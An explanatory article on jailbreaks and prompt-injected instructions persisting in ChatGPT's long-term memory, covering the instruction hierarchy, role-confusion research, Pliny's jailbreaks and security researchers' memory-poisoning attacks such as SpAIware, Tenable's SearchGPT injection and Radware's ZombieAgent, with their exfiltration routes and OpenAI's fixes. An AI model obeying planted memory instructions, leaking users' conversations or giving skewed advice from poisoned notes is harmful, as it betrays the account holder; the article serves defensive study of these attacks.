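# Jailbreaks stored in ChatGPT's long-term memory

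## How ChatGPT's memory carries text from one conversation to the next

A stored jailbreak is a set of instructions in a chatbot's long-term memory that gets the chatbot to produce things its safety training or rules should make it refuse. Ordinarily, a jailbreak lasts only for the conversation in which someone types it. The idea of a stored jailbreak drew attention in 2024, when the pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator showed that OpenAI's ChatGPT could save such instructions and begin later conversations with them in place.

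### Jailbreaks, context and the system prompt

A jailbreak, stored or not, is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or rules should make it refuse. The user supplies text that influences the model's reply as any other text would, so nobody has to break into OpenAI's servers.

A language model continues the text it is given. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, which are numbers that stay fixed while people use it. Anything else that affects a reply must be in the context, which is all the text the model receives when it writes that reply. The user sees only part of the context. The system prompt comes before the user's first message and contains instructions from the operator, which for ChatGPT is OpenAI. These cover such things as today's date, the available tools and how to behave. When the user starts a new conversation, the context has a fresh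 system prompt and none of the old messages, so without memory, a jailbreak from an earlier conversation no longer affects the model's replies.

### One saved memory, step by step

OpenAI had released no technical details of the memory feature when all subscribers to the paid Plus plan got it in April 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces "Memory" feature for ChatGPT Plus users* (2024). Most of what outsiders know comes from asking ChatGPT to print its own system prompt. The programmer Simon Willison did this the day after the feature was announced, in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). The security researcher Johann Rehberger later found the same arrangement and described it in *ChatGPT*, on his blog Embrace The Red. These printouts are imperfect evidence because they can include invented details. A later one that Rehberger obtained listed "memory-wipe events" that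 had never happened. The general layout is safer to rely on than the exact wording, because both men found it and Rehberger checked it again on two accounts in 2025.

In Rehberger's harmless example, a user writes, "Please remember that I like cookies." The system prompt already describes a tool named bio. A tool is a function that the surrounding software runs when the model writes a message in an agreed form. The description that Willison extracted contains the instruction to "write whatever information you want to remember" and adds that the information will appear in future conversations. So the model addresses a short message to the bio tool, the software files it as a note, called a saved memory, and a "Memory updated" label appears above the reply.

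When the user starts a new conversation the next day, the software assembles the system prompt and lists the user's notes near the end, under the heading "Model Set Context". One entry in a printout from 2025 had a date followed by the words "The user likes ice cream and cookies." If the user now asks for a birthday dessert, the prompt includes that line, so the model may well suggest cookies.

Saving or recalling a note doesn't change the model's weights. ChatGPT's users share the same models, and one user's notes go only into that user's own context. Switching memory off or deleting a note keeps the note out of the next conversation without any retraining. OpenAI may use people's chats and memories to train its models unless they opt out, but that process is separate from the one that brings a note into a later conversation.

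Since July 2023, ChatGPT had offered "custom instructions", a box in the settings where users write directions that apply to every chat. Memory, introduced in 2024, also let the model itself save text in the middle of a conversation. This is convenient for users, but it means that text from other sources, such as a web page or a shared file, could also end up in memory.

### Why a note can work as an instruction

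OpenAI always meant memory to hold more than facts like the one in the cookie note. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) gives the example of a user who likes meeting notes to have headlines, bullets and a list of action items at the bottom. ChatGPT remembers this and writes up later meetings the same way. Two years later, OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post about a redesign of memory, listed instructions for how ChatGPT should respond as one form a remembered preference can take. Notes like these are useful only if they can change the model's behaviour. This creates a problem, because "the user prefers answers without refusals" has the same grammar as "the user prefers bullet points" and reaches the model through the same channel.

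Model developers' main answer to conflicts of this sort is the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by where they come from. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, in which system messages outrank messages from developers (the people who build applications on the model), which outrank users' messages, which outrank tool outputs such as the text of a web page. The procedure starts with all possible replies and goes through the roles from highest to lowest. If some of the remaining replies satisfy a role's instructions, it keeps only those. If none do, it ignores that role's instructions.

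If the two notes are treated as user text under the hierarchy, the model can follow the formatting note, because many permitted replies contain bullet points. No permitted reply can satisfy a note that demands what a system rule forbids, so in theory the model should disregard a stored jailbreak of this kind.

It is less clear that a saved memory counts as user text, because the user prompted it, the model worded it, and the software put it inside the system prompt. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that models learn a small, fixed set of ranks in training, fewer than five, and also allows for several instructions within one message. None of OpenAI's four ranks is for notes that a model has written about its user. If the model treats such a note as system text, the note has the same rank as the safety rules, and the procedure above doesn't specify which of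 two system instructions the model should follow. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) warns more generally that when software labels text as privileged, a model trained on the hierarchy gives that text more influence, whether or not it deserved the label.

All of this assumes that models rely on the labels. A model receives rules, notes and requests as one continuous stream of text, with tags marking where each role's part begins and ends. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models track those tags. They put identical passages of ordinary web text inside the tags of five different roles, then trained a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity) to tell which tag the model had seen. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

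Ye and colleagues then ran the probe on a conversation about gardening that included the model's reasoning. The reasoning passages registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user tags, which mislabeled the reasoning as user text. Across four models, text that read like a user's message still registered as user text at 76% to 88% when its tags marked it as tool output. They use the term role confusion for this effect, in which the way a text is written counts for more than its label.

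The confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent send out a private file by planting a command in a web page, the attack worked 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly.

The probe's reading for "system text" fell steadily the later a passage appeared, and inserting extra system tags did not restore it. ChatGPT's saved memories sit towards the end of a long system prompt. The system label may therefore raise a note's authority while its late position lowers it, and its final authority probably depends a good deal on how the note is written. This is an inference, because the experiments used chats and web pages, not saved memories. The probes also covered only four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the attacks were tested on nothing newer than the GPT-5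 family, whereas ChatGPT's main chat has run on GPT-6 since October 2026.

Training can help models keep to the hierarchy. Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, trained GPT-5-Mini further against an automated attacker that kept looking for ways round it. Averaged over 16 benchmarks, the share of cases in which the model followed the higher-ranking instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the model still failed about one time in eight. Ye and colleagues suspect that defences of this general type teach models to recognise familiar attacks rather than who is speaking. Guo and colleagues also measured gains on attacks held out of training, which is some evidence against that suspicion but doesn't settle the question. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), published four months later, still describes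 the hierarchy as brittle in evaluations of commercial models.

### What users could see and change, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI began testing memory on 13 February 2024 with a small portion of free and Plus users. It opened the feature to Plus subscribers outside Europe and Korea on 29 April, and had extended it to free, Team and Enterprise accounts by 5 September. In the first version, users could read every saved note in the settings, delete notes one at a time or all at once, tell ChatGPT in conversation to forget something, or turn memory off. Deleting the chat that had produced a note did not delete the note. The September version also let users open the full list directly from the "Memory updated" label.

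A stored instruction was therefore about as easy to find as it has ever been, because it sat in a list in plain language, but the user still had to check the list. Memory was on by default, and the label appeared only when a note was written or changed, not each time an old note influenced a reply.

That changed on 10 April 2025, when OpenAI gave paying users chat-history memory, which lets ChatGPT draw information from past conversations without anyone saving it as a separate note. Free users got a lighter version on 3 June. Rehberger again had ChatGPT print its system prompt, and in Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* he described several new sections below the saved notes. His main account had 15 entries on how he supposedly liked his answers, 8 on past topics and 14 on him as a person, plus a record of about 40 recent conversations that included every message he had typed. One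 entry was about his tests of "AI manipulation", so a habit of jailbreaking could become part of the profile.

Users could not open this profile or correct it. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, gave a mild example of the effect. He asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume, and the picture came back with a sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives, which he had not mentioned in that conversation. With the old notes he could see what ChatGPT had recorded and delete what he didn't want; now his remedies were to turn the feature off or to archive individual chats so that they stopped counting. (In August 2025 OpenAI added project-only memory, which confines recall to a single project.)

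This made stored instructions harder to find. An instruction might survive in a profile that the settings did not show, or as the user's own words in the record of recent messages, and deleting every saved memory would remove neither. It also made other people's reports harder to judge. Rehberger warned that odd ChatGPT behaviour shown on social media, including jailbreaks, might depend heavily on what the system had gathered about the person posting it.

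In 2026 OpenAI restored some of users' ability to see what ChatGPT's memory draws on. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, paying users could see from 15 January which past chats had informed an answer about their history, and from 5 May a "Sources" button showed users on all consumer plans the notes, chats and custom instructions behind a personalised reply. On 4 June the company began rolling out what it calls improved memory. A background process now reviews past conversations and keeps a synthesis of them up to date, replacing the list of separate notes. Users can read and correct a summary page, delete what it shows, turn memory off or, where the option is available, switch back to the older list.

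The current system is easier to inspect than the 2025 profile but harder than the 2024 list. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may leave out details, and the sources view may not show everything that shaped a reply. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces later references to an item but does not delete its source. To remove the item fully, a user may have to delete it from the summary, saved memories, the original chat and any file or connected app that repeats it.

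The redesign could also make a stored instruction less effective, because a process that keeps rewriting memories might blur or drop the wording a jailbreak depends on. ChatGPT also doesn't always follow what it remembers. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reported that in OpenAI's own tests, adherence to ordinary user preferences, which the company wanted the model to respect, rose from 55.3% with the 2025 system to 71.3% with the new one.

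Throughout these changes, OpenAI has also offered temporary chats, which never add to memory. At first they did not use existing memories either. Since 27 August 2026, users have been able to choose, before starting a temporary chat, whether it may draw on their memories; by default it does not. Someone who suspects a stored instruction can ask the same question several times in an ordinary chat and in an unpersonalised temporary one. A consistent difference would point to memory, but custom instructions or plugins could also explain it, since the unpersonalised chat leaves those out too.

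## Pliny's 2024 demonstrations and what they show

### Pliny's work and views

OpenAI released GPT-4o, then its most capable model, at about 10:30 a.m. California time on 13 May 2024, two weeks after opening memory to most Plus subscribers. At 2:29 p.m., Pliny the Liberator, who also went by Pliny the Prompter, posted a jailbreak for it on X. According to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024), anyone who pasted the text into ChatGPT could get explicit song lyrics or an attempted diagnosis from an X-ray image.

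By then Pliny, who had started jailbreaking models only about nine months earlier, had also broken through the restrictions on models from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Pliny publishes many of the prompts in an open collection called L1B3RT4S. *Jailbreaking AGI*, a December 2025 episode of the Latent Space podcast, distinguishes "hard" jailbreaks, which are templates that work as a single input, from "soft" ones, which lead a model towards a forbidden answer over many turns. A hard jailbreak could be saved in a memory note more or less unchanged. A soft one has no single passage to save, although chat-history memory might carry some of the conversation forward.

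Pliny told VentureBeat that guardrails and content filters are "relatively fruitless endeavors", and that most AI companies probably recognise public jailbreaking as "a public service". These views are somewhat at odds, because Pliny defended jailbreaking in the same interview as the best chance of finding harmful vulnerabilities and patching them, which would be of little use if patches were fruitless. Pliny also said that systems with strict filters that wipe the whole conversation were among the hardest to jailbreak, so at least some filters had an effect.

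Pliny's later position is easier to defend. In the podcast, Pliny and a fellow jailbreaker, John V, dismissed guardrails as security theater and argued that real AI security belongs in the system around the model. Memory is part of that system, and OpenAI can change what ChatGPT may save, or how it presents saved notes to the model, without retraining the model. Someone who shares Pliny's low opinion of safety training could therefore still think stored jailbreaks are worth fixing.

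In May 2024 Pliny reported receiving "my fair share of warnings" from AI companies but no bans, and said the companies that had been in touch were impressed. Later that month OpenAI took down a jailbroken version of ChatGPT that Pliny had built. It banned Pliny's account in April 2025 and then reinstated it. There is no sign that the ban was related to memory, and by then Pliny had been publishing many kinds of jailbreaks for more than a year and a half.

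### The memory demonstrations

Pliny's demonstrations with memory are much harder to document than the GPT-4o jailbreak. They circulated as posts on X, and the main press coverage of Pliny from 2024 describes other work. Only the general claim that stored jailbreaks worked is available. The dates of the posts, the model, the kind of instruction saved and the replies that followed are unconfirmed.

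The claim is plausible given how the bio tool works, but it depends on three conditions. ChatGPT has to write the note, the wording it chooses has to keep whatever made the jailbreak effective, and in a later conversation the note has to make the model comply with a request it would otherwise have refused.

A "Memory updated" label shows only that ChatGPT saved something to memory. A screenshot of the saved note would show what it saved, but neither image would show that the note works as a jailbreak. Showing that requires a new conversation in which the model answers a request it normally refuses, and some reason to think the note caused it to answer.

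### What a screenshot can establish

One authentic screenshot is enough to refute the claim that a safeguard never fails. This matters a lot in security, because a real failure gives the company something to investigate, whether it happens half the time or once in a thousand attempts. But one screenshot is a poor basis for judging how well a technique works.

Pliny's own account of jailbreaking helps explain why. Pliny told VentureBeat that when people complained a prompt had stopped working, it took only "a few retries or a couple of word changes" to revive it. People who work this way will often fail before they succeed, and they have little reason to post the failures. If a model with no stored note complies with a request one time in five, someone who tries five times has a 67% chance of at least one success to screenshot (1 − 0.8⁵), and the screenshot will look the same as one from a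 model that complies every time. Even a success on a single attempt excludes only success rates below 5%, at 95% confidence.

The model might also have complied without the note. Pliny listed GPT-4o among the easiest models to jailbreak, and models sometimes answer a borderline request that they refused a minute earlier. Showing that the note caused a compliant answer would require testing the same request on the same model with memory off.

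A screenshot also doesn't show how long the effect lasts. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had patched the prompt of 13 May, while Pliny said in the interview that none of the jailbreaks had ever been fully patched. Both could be right if the original text stopped working but a slightly altered version still worked. That would matter especially for stored jailbreaks, because a saved note keeps the same wording until someone or something rewrites it, while someone pasting a prompt can adjust it each time it fails. A saved note could stop working within days and still appear in the user's list of memories.

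A link to a shared chat leaves out the memories that were in the context, though it looks like better evidence because ChatGPT produces it and the reader sees the conversation on OpenAI's own site. A user of X made this point in October 2024 in a community note (a correction that X's users write and rate) on a viral post unrelated to Pliny. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024) has a copy. The post evidently contrasted ChatGPT's answers in two cases. The note's writer objected that the links didn't prove authenticity, since a user "could embed hidden instructions in the memory feature". The writer then put the questions to ChatGPT in a temporary chat, got "Yes" both times, and concluded that the post was likely fake.

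That was a sensible check, though "likely fake" slightly overstates the result. The test showed how ChatGPT responded at least once without the poster's memories, so the poster's reply could still have come from those memories, custom instructions, or ordinary variation between replies. Only the account owner could have checked the saved memories for anything relevant.

In both Pliny's demonstrations and the viral chat, the decisive part of the context was in an account that readers could not open. Pliny was advertising a stored memory, while the person who posted the viral chat had a reason to hide any memory behind it.

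### Other places where instructions persist

ChatGPT could keep instructions between conversations before it had memory. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* had already treated the custom instructions box as a place where an attacker could leave text. Text saved in several other places also keeps affecting later replies.

| Where the text is | Whose conversations it reaches | Who can remove it |
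|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | Anyone using the account | The account's user |
| Custom instructions | Anyone using the account | The account's user |
| Custom GPT | Anyone who opens that GPT | Its creator, or OpenAI |
| Account name | Anyone using the account | The account's user |
| Web page | Anyone whose assistant reads the page | Whoever controls the page |

The best-documented example is a custom GPT, which is a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with standing instructions and can share with others. On 29 May 2024 Pliny released one called "GODMODE GPT" with a jailbreak already built in, so that people who opened it had nothing to paste. Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* (2024) described screenshots in which it gave instructions for making drugs, and reported that OpenAI removed it within hours. (The article credited it with bypassing all of the model's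 restrictions. Pliny's announcement had claimed only "most guardrails".)

GODMODE provided better evidence than the memory posts because other people could use it. The technology site BGR noted that Futurism, another news outlet, had tried it while it was live. Reporters could type in their own requests instead of relying on the pictures its creator selected. Outsiders couldn't test a memory in Pliny's account. They could only try to recreate the note in their own accounts, where ChatGPT might word it differently or decline to save it.

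Stored jailbreaks are also harder for OpenAI to remove. GODMODE was a single custom GPT at a public address, so OpenAI cut off everyone at once by taking it down. If a thousand people save a jailbreak to memory, the notes are spread across a thousand private accounts, probably in many different wordings. OpenAI would have to search users' memories for them, screen notes as ChatGPT writes them, or train its models to ignore them. But each note reaches only one account, and someone has to create it, so a custom GPT was a far better way to spread a jailbreak to the public while it stayed up.

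The account name is a more unusual place to put an instruction. A researcher who posts as @LLMSherpa found that ChatGPT's system prompt included the user's account name, and changed his or her own to an instruction to print the system prompt whenever the user asked about bananas. ChatGPT followed the instruction, according to Cyber Security News' *New Prompt Insertion Attack*, which appeared around August 2025. This is a clearer demonstration than most because ChatGPT had no ordinary reason to answer a question about bananas with its system prompt.

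Cyber Security News suggested that the instruction worked because text in the system prompt carries more authority, and warned that attacks of this kind are almost impossible to defend against. The explanation is reasonable, but the demonstration doesn't test it because it doesn't compare the result with the same instruction typed as an ordinary message. Willison and Rehberger had each obtained the system prompt just by asking, so the banana test doesn't show that an account name could overcome a refusal to give dangerous information. The warning seems too pessimistic, because OpenAI could shorten the name, remove anything that reads like a command, or leave the name out of the prompt. Memory is harder to protect because users want ChatGPT to keep some of the instructions in it.

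Text can also persist outside anyone's account. In early 2025 Pliny claimed to have jailbroken Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with an eleven-word prompt. The prompt supposedly led the model's search tool to instructions that Pliny had put on the web months before, and the model then recited obscene rap lyrics. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reported this as Pliny's claim, but the prompt alone may have jailbroken the model. Someone would have to run the same prompt with the search tool off to find out.

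Latent Space said that a divider Pliny uses in prompts is so deeply embedded in models' weights that it appears unprompted in WhatsApp messages. If so, the models learned the divider in training, and users would not be able to remove it by changing their settings. But the show notes don't include a test of this claim, and a model could also have picked up the divider from its context.

### Why not just paste the prompt?

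It is unclear what memory adds for people who jailbreak their own accounts, since they already have the prompt and could paste it at the start of each conversation. Pliny's GPT-4o jailbreak required only copying and pasting text.

The objection is mostly right about the answers themselves. There is no obvious reason why a saved note should get more out of a model than the same text typed by the user, unless the model gives the note extra authority for being in the system prompt. The note may well get less, because ChatGPT words its own memories, and changing a couple of words can presumably break a jailbreak, since it can also revive one.

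Storing a jailbreak in memory saves a person at a keyboard a little effort compared with re-entering it in each conversation. It would save more for someone who starts dozens of conversations a day, or who uses ChatGPT by voice, where reciting a long prompt is hardly practical. These are inferences from how the feature works, since the coverage of Pliny's jailbreaks doesn't compare the two methods.

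A more important difference is that a stored jailbreak does not appear in the visible conversation. Anyone who reads a chat with a pasted jailbreak can see why the model misbehaved, but when the jailbreak is stored, they see only an ordinary question and an answer that ChatGPT should not have given. The community note of October 2024 documents a version of this problem, since readers of a shared chat could not rule out a hidden memory. A safety filter that checked only the user's latest message would also miss a stored jailbreak. A filter that checked the model's answer would work as well as it does against a pasted one, because a forbidden answer looks the same however the user obtained it.

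A jailbreak saved in memory also applies to anyone else who uses the account, and families and small offices sometimes share a login. A teenager who opens a parent's ChatGPT could get answers from a model with standing instructions not to refuse, without having asked for those instructions or knowing they exist. This too is inferred from how memory works, not taken from a reported incident. A pasted jailbreak prompt affects only the conversation it is pasted into.

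The objection also assumes that the person who benefits from the note put it there. When the note comes from a web page or file that someone else prepared, the account owner never had a prompt to paste.

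## Memories planted by outsiders and OpenAI's response

People who save a jailbreak in their own ChatGPT account know what they saved and want its effects. When an outsider gets ChatGPT to save a memory in another person's account, the account holder is the victim and may never learn that it exists.

Outsiders usually plant memories through indirect prompt injection. An attacker puts instructions in a web page, file or email, and the model follows them while reading the text for a user, who may have asked only for a summary. The effect normally ends with the conversation, but memory poisoning carries it into later ones. Memory poisoning is the planting of false or hostile content in an assistant's memory without the user's intent. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, explains that the assistant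 may act on a planted instruction weeks later, "in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with".

An attacker can plant a harmful note without having to overcome a refusal. ChatGPT has no reason to refuse to save a user's health condition or favourite supplier, so a false note about either only has to look like something the user would want saved.

### Rehberger's demonstrations in 2024

In May 2024, within weeks of memory reaching most Plus subscribers, Johann Rehberger tried three ways of planting false memories in ChatGPT and described them on Embrace The Red. One was a Google Drive document that a user brought into a chat. ChatGPT saved each bullet point as a memory and used the false memories in a new conversation. Rehberger could add dozens of memories at once this way, and an injection could also delete every memory the user already had. Another was an uploaded image, which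 also worked.

The third was a web page, and ChatGPT at first refused to use the bio tool. Rehberger wondered whether OpenAI's software blocked tools once a chat contained text from the web. He then got past the refusals a few times, though not reliably, and concluded that they came only from the model, or perhaps from a second model checking for instructions. OpenAI had apparently strengthened the protections on browsing without announcing it, but he found no similar protection for documents or images.

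When Rehberger reported that outside text could make ChatGPT save memories, OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability.

Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance* describes a planted memory, worded as a preference about answers, that made ChatGPT answer every later question with a false maintenance notice. This denial of service, an attack that stops people from using something, lasted across conversations until the user found and deleted the memory.

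The most serious demonstration combined memory with an older flaw. ChatGPT can display images from other websites, and the app has to contact the host site to load them. Rehberger told OpenAI in April 2023 that an injection could use that contact for exfiltration (sending a user's data to an outside party without permission). In December 2023 OpenAI added a check called url_safe, which tests whether a link or image is safe to show. But each app had to run the check itself, and at first only the web version did. The iOS app stayed vulnerable, and according to Rehberger the macOS and Android apps still shipped with the same vulnerability in 2024.

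Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* shows the result in the macOS app. The user opened an untrusted website through ChatGPT once, and the page planted a note in ChatGPT's memory. From then on, ChatGPT used an image too faint to see to send the attacker everything the user typed and every reply, including in new conversations. Without memory, the attacker would have received at most the rest of one conversation.

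Rehberger reported this in June 2024. His injection stopped working in July, but he found another that worked. In September OpenAI fixed the leak in version 1.2024.247 of the macOS app, and he presented the attack publicly on 20 September. He said the fix covered only the leak, and that a website or document could still make ChatGPT store whatever memories its author wanted.

### Tenable, LayerX and Radware in 2025

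By the end of 2024, ChatGPT's defence for browsing looked stronger. The security company Tenable found that ChatGPT used a separate model, which called itself SearchGPT, to open web pages, and that this model had no access to the user's memories. A malicious page could therefore mislead SearchGPT, but in theory it couldn't reach anything private.

The attack worked because SearchGPT's answer went back into the user's conversation with ChatGPT. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* describes how a comment under a blog post could get SearchGPT to include instructions in its summary, which ChatGPT then followed, updating its memory. The attacker didn't need to control the website, since many news sites and blogs let anyone comment. Tenable sent OpenAI a full report on 30 December 2024 and asked for an update six times between 12 January and 16 March 2025. Its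 timeline shows no answer to those requests.

OpenAI was more responsive about a second route. ChatGPT accepts links that contain a prompt, and in April 2025 Tenable reported that ChatGPT submitted the prompt as soon as someone clicked the link. The prompt could tell ChatGPT to save an instruction to memory. Ranking instructions by source would not help much, because ChatGPT received the attacker's text as the user's own message. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*, OpenAI had released a fix to all users by 30 April, but Tenable found on 6 May that the problem persisted. On 11 July, three days before Tenable planned to publish, OpenAI replied that it had added protections against automatic submission, which rely on a browser signal that shows whether a request came from another site.

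Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published on 5 November 2025, collected seven flaws and attack techniques. In its memory demonstration, a planted note caused ChatGPT to leak private information with every reply. The url_safe check didn't stop this because it allowed Bing's links even when they redirected to other sites. Tenable had worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws, and had confirmed that several attacks still worked on GPT-5. However, it demonstrated the memory attack only on GPT-4o, so the report is weak evidence about memory on GPT-5.

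In October 2025 another security company, LayerX, reported a way to write memories without prompt injection. A malicious website could use the victim's existing login to send ChatGPT a forged request that added instructions to the account's memory. Training a model to ignore hostile text would not have prevented this, since the attack did not depend on getting the model to save anything.

*ZombieAgent*, by Zvika Babo of the security company Radware, describes the most elaborate attack. By then ChatGPT could connect to services such as Gmail through a feature called Connectors, and OpenAI had added two safeguards to separate outside content from memory. A chat that had used a connector couldn't then use memory, and ChatGPT would not open a web address that an attacker had placed in memory.

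Babo found that the first barrier worked in only one direction. ChatGPT could still use a connector after reading its memories, and instructions in a file that the user shared could still create, change or delete notes. One shared file was enough to plant two standing rules. One rule made ChatGPT open an email from the attacker every time the user sent a message, and carry out the email's instructions before answering. The other made it save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The email contained the web addresses ChatGPT needed for the leak, so the second barrier did not apply. An attacker could presumably change the instructions by sending a new email, without altering the victim's ChatGPT memory again.

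Radware also altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful medical advice. This attack did not require any data to leave the account.

Babo reported the attack on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, the company that handles such reports for OpenAI, and Bugcrowd reproduced it four days later. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December. Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. Radware didn't specify in its timeline whether the fix stopped files from writing memories or only stopped the leak.

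### A safety issue or a security vulnerability?

Rehberger's 2024 reports to OpenAI described an attack that planted notes in ChatGPT's memory and leaked data. OpenAI treated the leak as a vulnerability and fixed it within about three months, but classed the planting of notes as a model safety issue. Rehberger wrote that he would like to understand the reasoning.

There is a reasonable case for treating the leak differently from the planting of notes. The leak happened because one version of the app lacked a check that another version already had, and engineers could add the check and confirm that it worked. The planting of notes comes largely from the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured, which nobody has a patch for. A rule against saving anything from a document would also block legitimate requests, such as asking ChatGPT to remember the house style in a company's writing guide.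 The harms differ too, since a user can delete a false note but can't take back a private conversation that has reached an attacker's server.

Rehberger replies that an outsider who changes data in someone's account has breached its security, whatever part the model played. Security engineers conventionally ask whether a system keeps data confidential, protects it from unauthorised changes and stays available to its users. The spyware breached confidentiality, the false memories were unauthorised changes, and the maintenance notice made the system unavailable.

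Rehberger also proposed remedies that did not depend on a better model. ChatGPT's software could stop using tools automatically once untrusted text entered a chat, ask the user before deleting all memories, and limit how many notes it saved at once. The barrier that Radware found between connectors and memory was a control of this kind. This strongly supports his case, because it means OpenAI could fix part of the problem in ordinary software. ZombieAgent got round the barrier, but attacks also got round url_safe, and OpenAI treated those leaks as security problems. The model's own tendency to follow text it should only read is the remaining argument for a separate category.

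OpenAI has since moved some way towards Rehberger's view. On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty, which pays researchers for reports of serious risks that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities. It covers text from a third party that hijacks a victim's agent and gets it to do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The two bounty teams can pass reports to each other, so a report like Rehberger's first one could now reach the right team. Jailbreaks remain outside the programme, so the same stored words could be in scope if a stranger had planted them but not if the account holder had saved them.

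The programme still might not cover every planted memory. The category refers to agents, and it's unclear whether a false note saved in an ordinary chat would count as a harmful action. The attack must also work at least half the time. That threshold makes reports easier to check, but an attacker who can leave the same comment on many popular pages doesn't need such a high rate. If the injection works one time in ten and a thousand people ask ChatGPT to summarise those pages, about a hundred of them will have the false note in their ChatGPT memory.

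MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, now lists memory poisoning as a technique. In December 2026, OpenAI called prompt injection "a known security risk" on its help page *Lockdown Mode*.

### Which routes OpenAI has closed

| Route into memory | Latest result described above | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Document from a connected app | Worked for Rehberger, May 2024 | Later stopped chats that had used a connector from using memory |
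| Uploaded file | Worked for Radware, September 2025 | Fixed the reported attack in December 2025; extent of the fix unclear |
| Web page | Worked for Tenable on GPT-4o, published November 2025 | No fix in Tenable's advisory, whose last entry is from March 2025 |
| Link containing a prompt | Still worked after a first fix, May 2025 | Added protections against automatic submission, July 2025 |
| Forged web request | Worked for LayerX, October 2025 | Unclear |

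All these tests came before OpenAI redesigned memory in June 2026 and before ChatGPT's main chat moved to GPT-6, so they don't show that any of the routes is open today. But several fixes and barriers turned out to be incomplete, which is a reason to run new tests before assuming the routes are closed.

According to OpenAI's current page *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, some app calls, sensitive sources, research workflows and connected content "can block new Memory writes", but ChatGPT may still create memories from connected information when permitted. OpenAI's help page on memory lists content from connected apps, such as Gmail, among the sources that memory can draw on. Anyone can send a person an email, so this could give outsiders a way to influence ChatGPT's picture of a user without getting it to save a separate note. This risk is an inference from the design, and OpenAI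 may filter such content.

Defences against leaks have advanced further. In January 2026 OpenAI described its safeguards in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* and an accompanying paper. ChatGPT can freely open web addresses that OpenAI's crawler has already found, but the system treats addresses ChatGPT makes up during a conversation as unsafe. When the system detects that information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer.

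In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger called this a significant improvement. He thought small leaks were still possible and worried that some of OpenAI's developers might not apply the safeguard in every product, as had happened with the macOS app. He also noted that the safeguard deals with data leaving ChatGPT and isn't claimed to stop injections.

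Since June 2026, users who handle sensitive data have been able to turn on Lockdown Mode, which restricts ChatGPT's contact with outside services. It doesn't change how memory works, and OpenAI warns that instructions in a cached web page or uploaded file can still affect answers. The security company Check Point found that web page previews inside ChatGPT could get round the restrictions and leak data, and OpenAI fixed this on 18 September (The Hacker News, *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction*, 2026). The flaw didn't involve memory, but a planted note can leak data only if there is a way to send it out of ChatGPT, and researchers were still finding new ways late in 2026.

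If a false note gets past the barriers and doesn't cause ChatGPT to send data out, the user is the main defence. Anyone would notice if ChatGPT claimed to be under maintenance for days, but a changed medical history or a slight preference for one brand produces answers that look normal. To find such a note, the user would have to check the memory settings without any obvious reason to do so. Some accounts have a version history for saved memories, which could help date a suspicious entry, but the newer memory summary can leave out things that ChatGPT uses. Rehberger joked that people would soon be cleaning up their parents' ChatGPT memories over the holidays, and wondered when antivirus-style tools for memory would appear.

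### Companies that plant recommendations

The attacks described so far were demonstrations by researchers, but in February 2026 Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were trying something similar as marketing. Its security researchers reviewed AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic and found about 50 distinct prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries.

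Most of the links were in "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking one opened the reader's assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asked for a summary of the page and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also tried to store whole passages of advertising. Several promoted health or financial sites, and one came from a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that let companies add such a button with almost no technical skill. The tools' makers advertised them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

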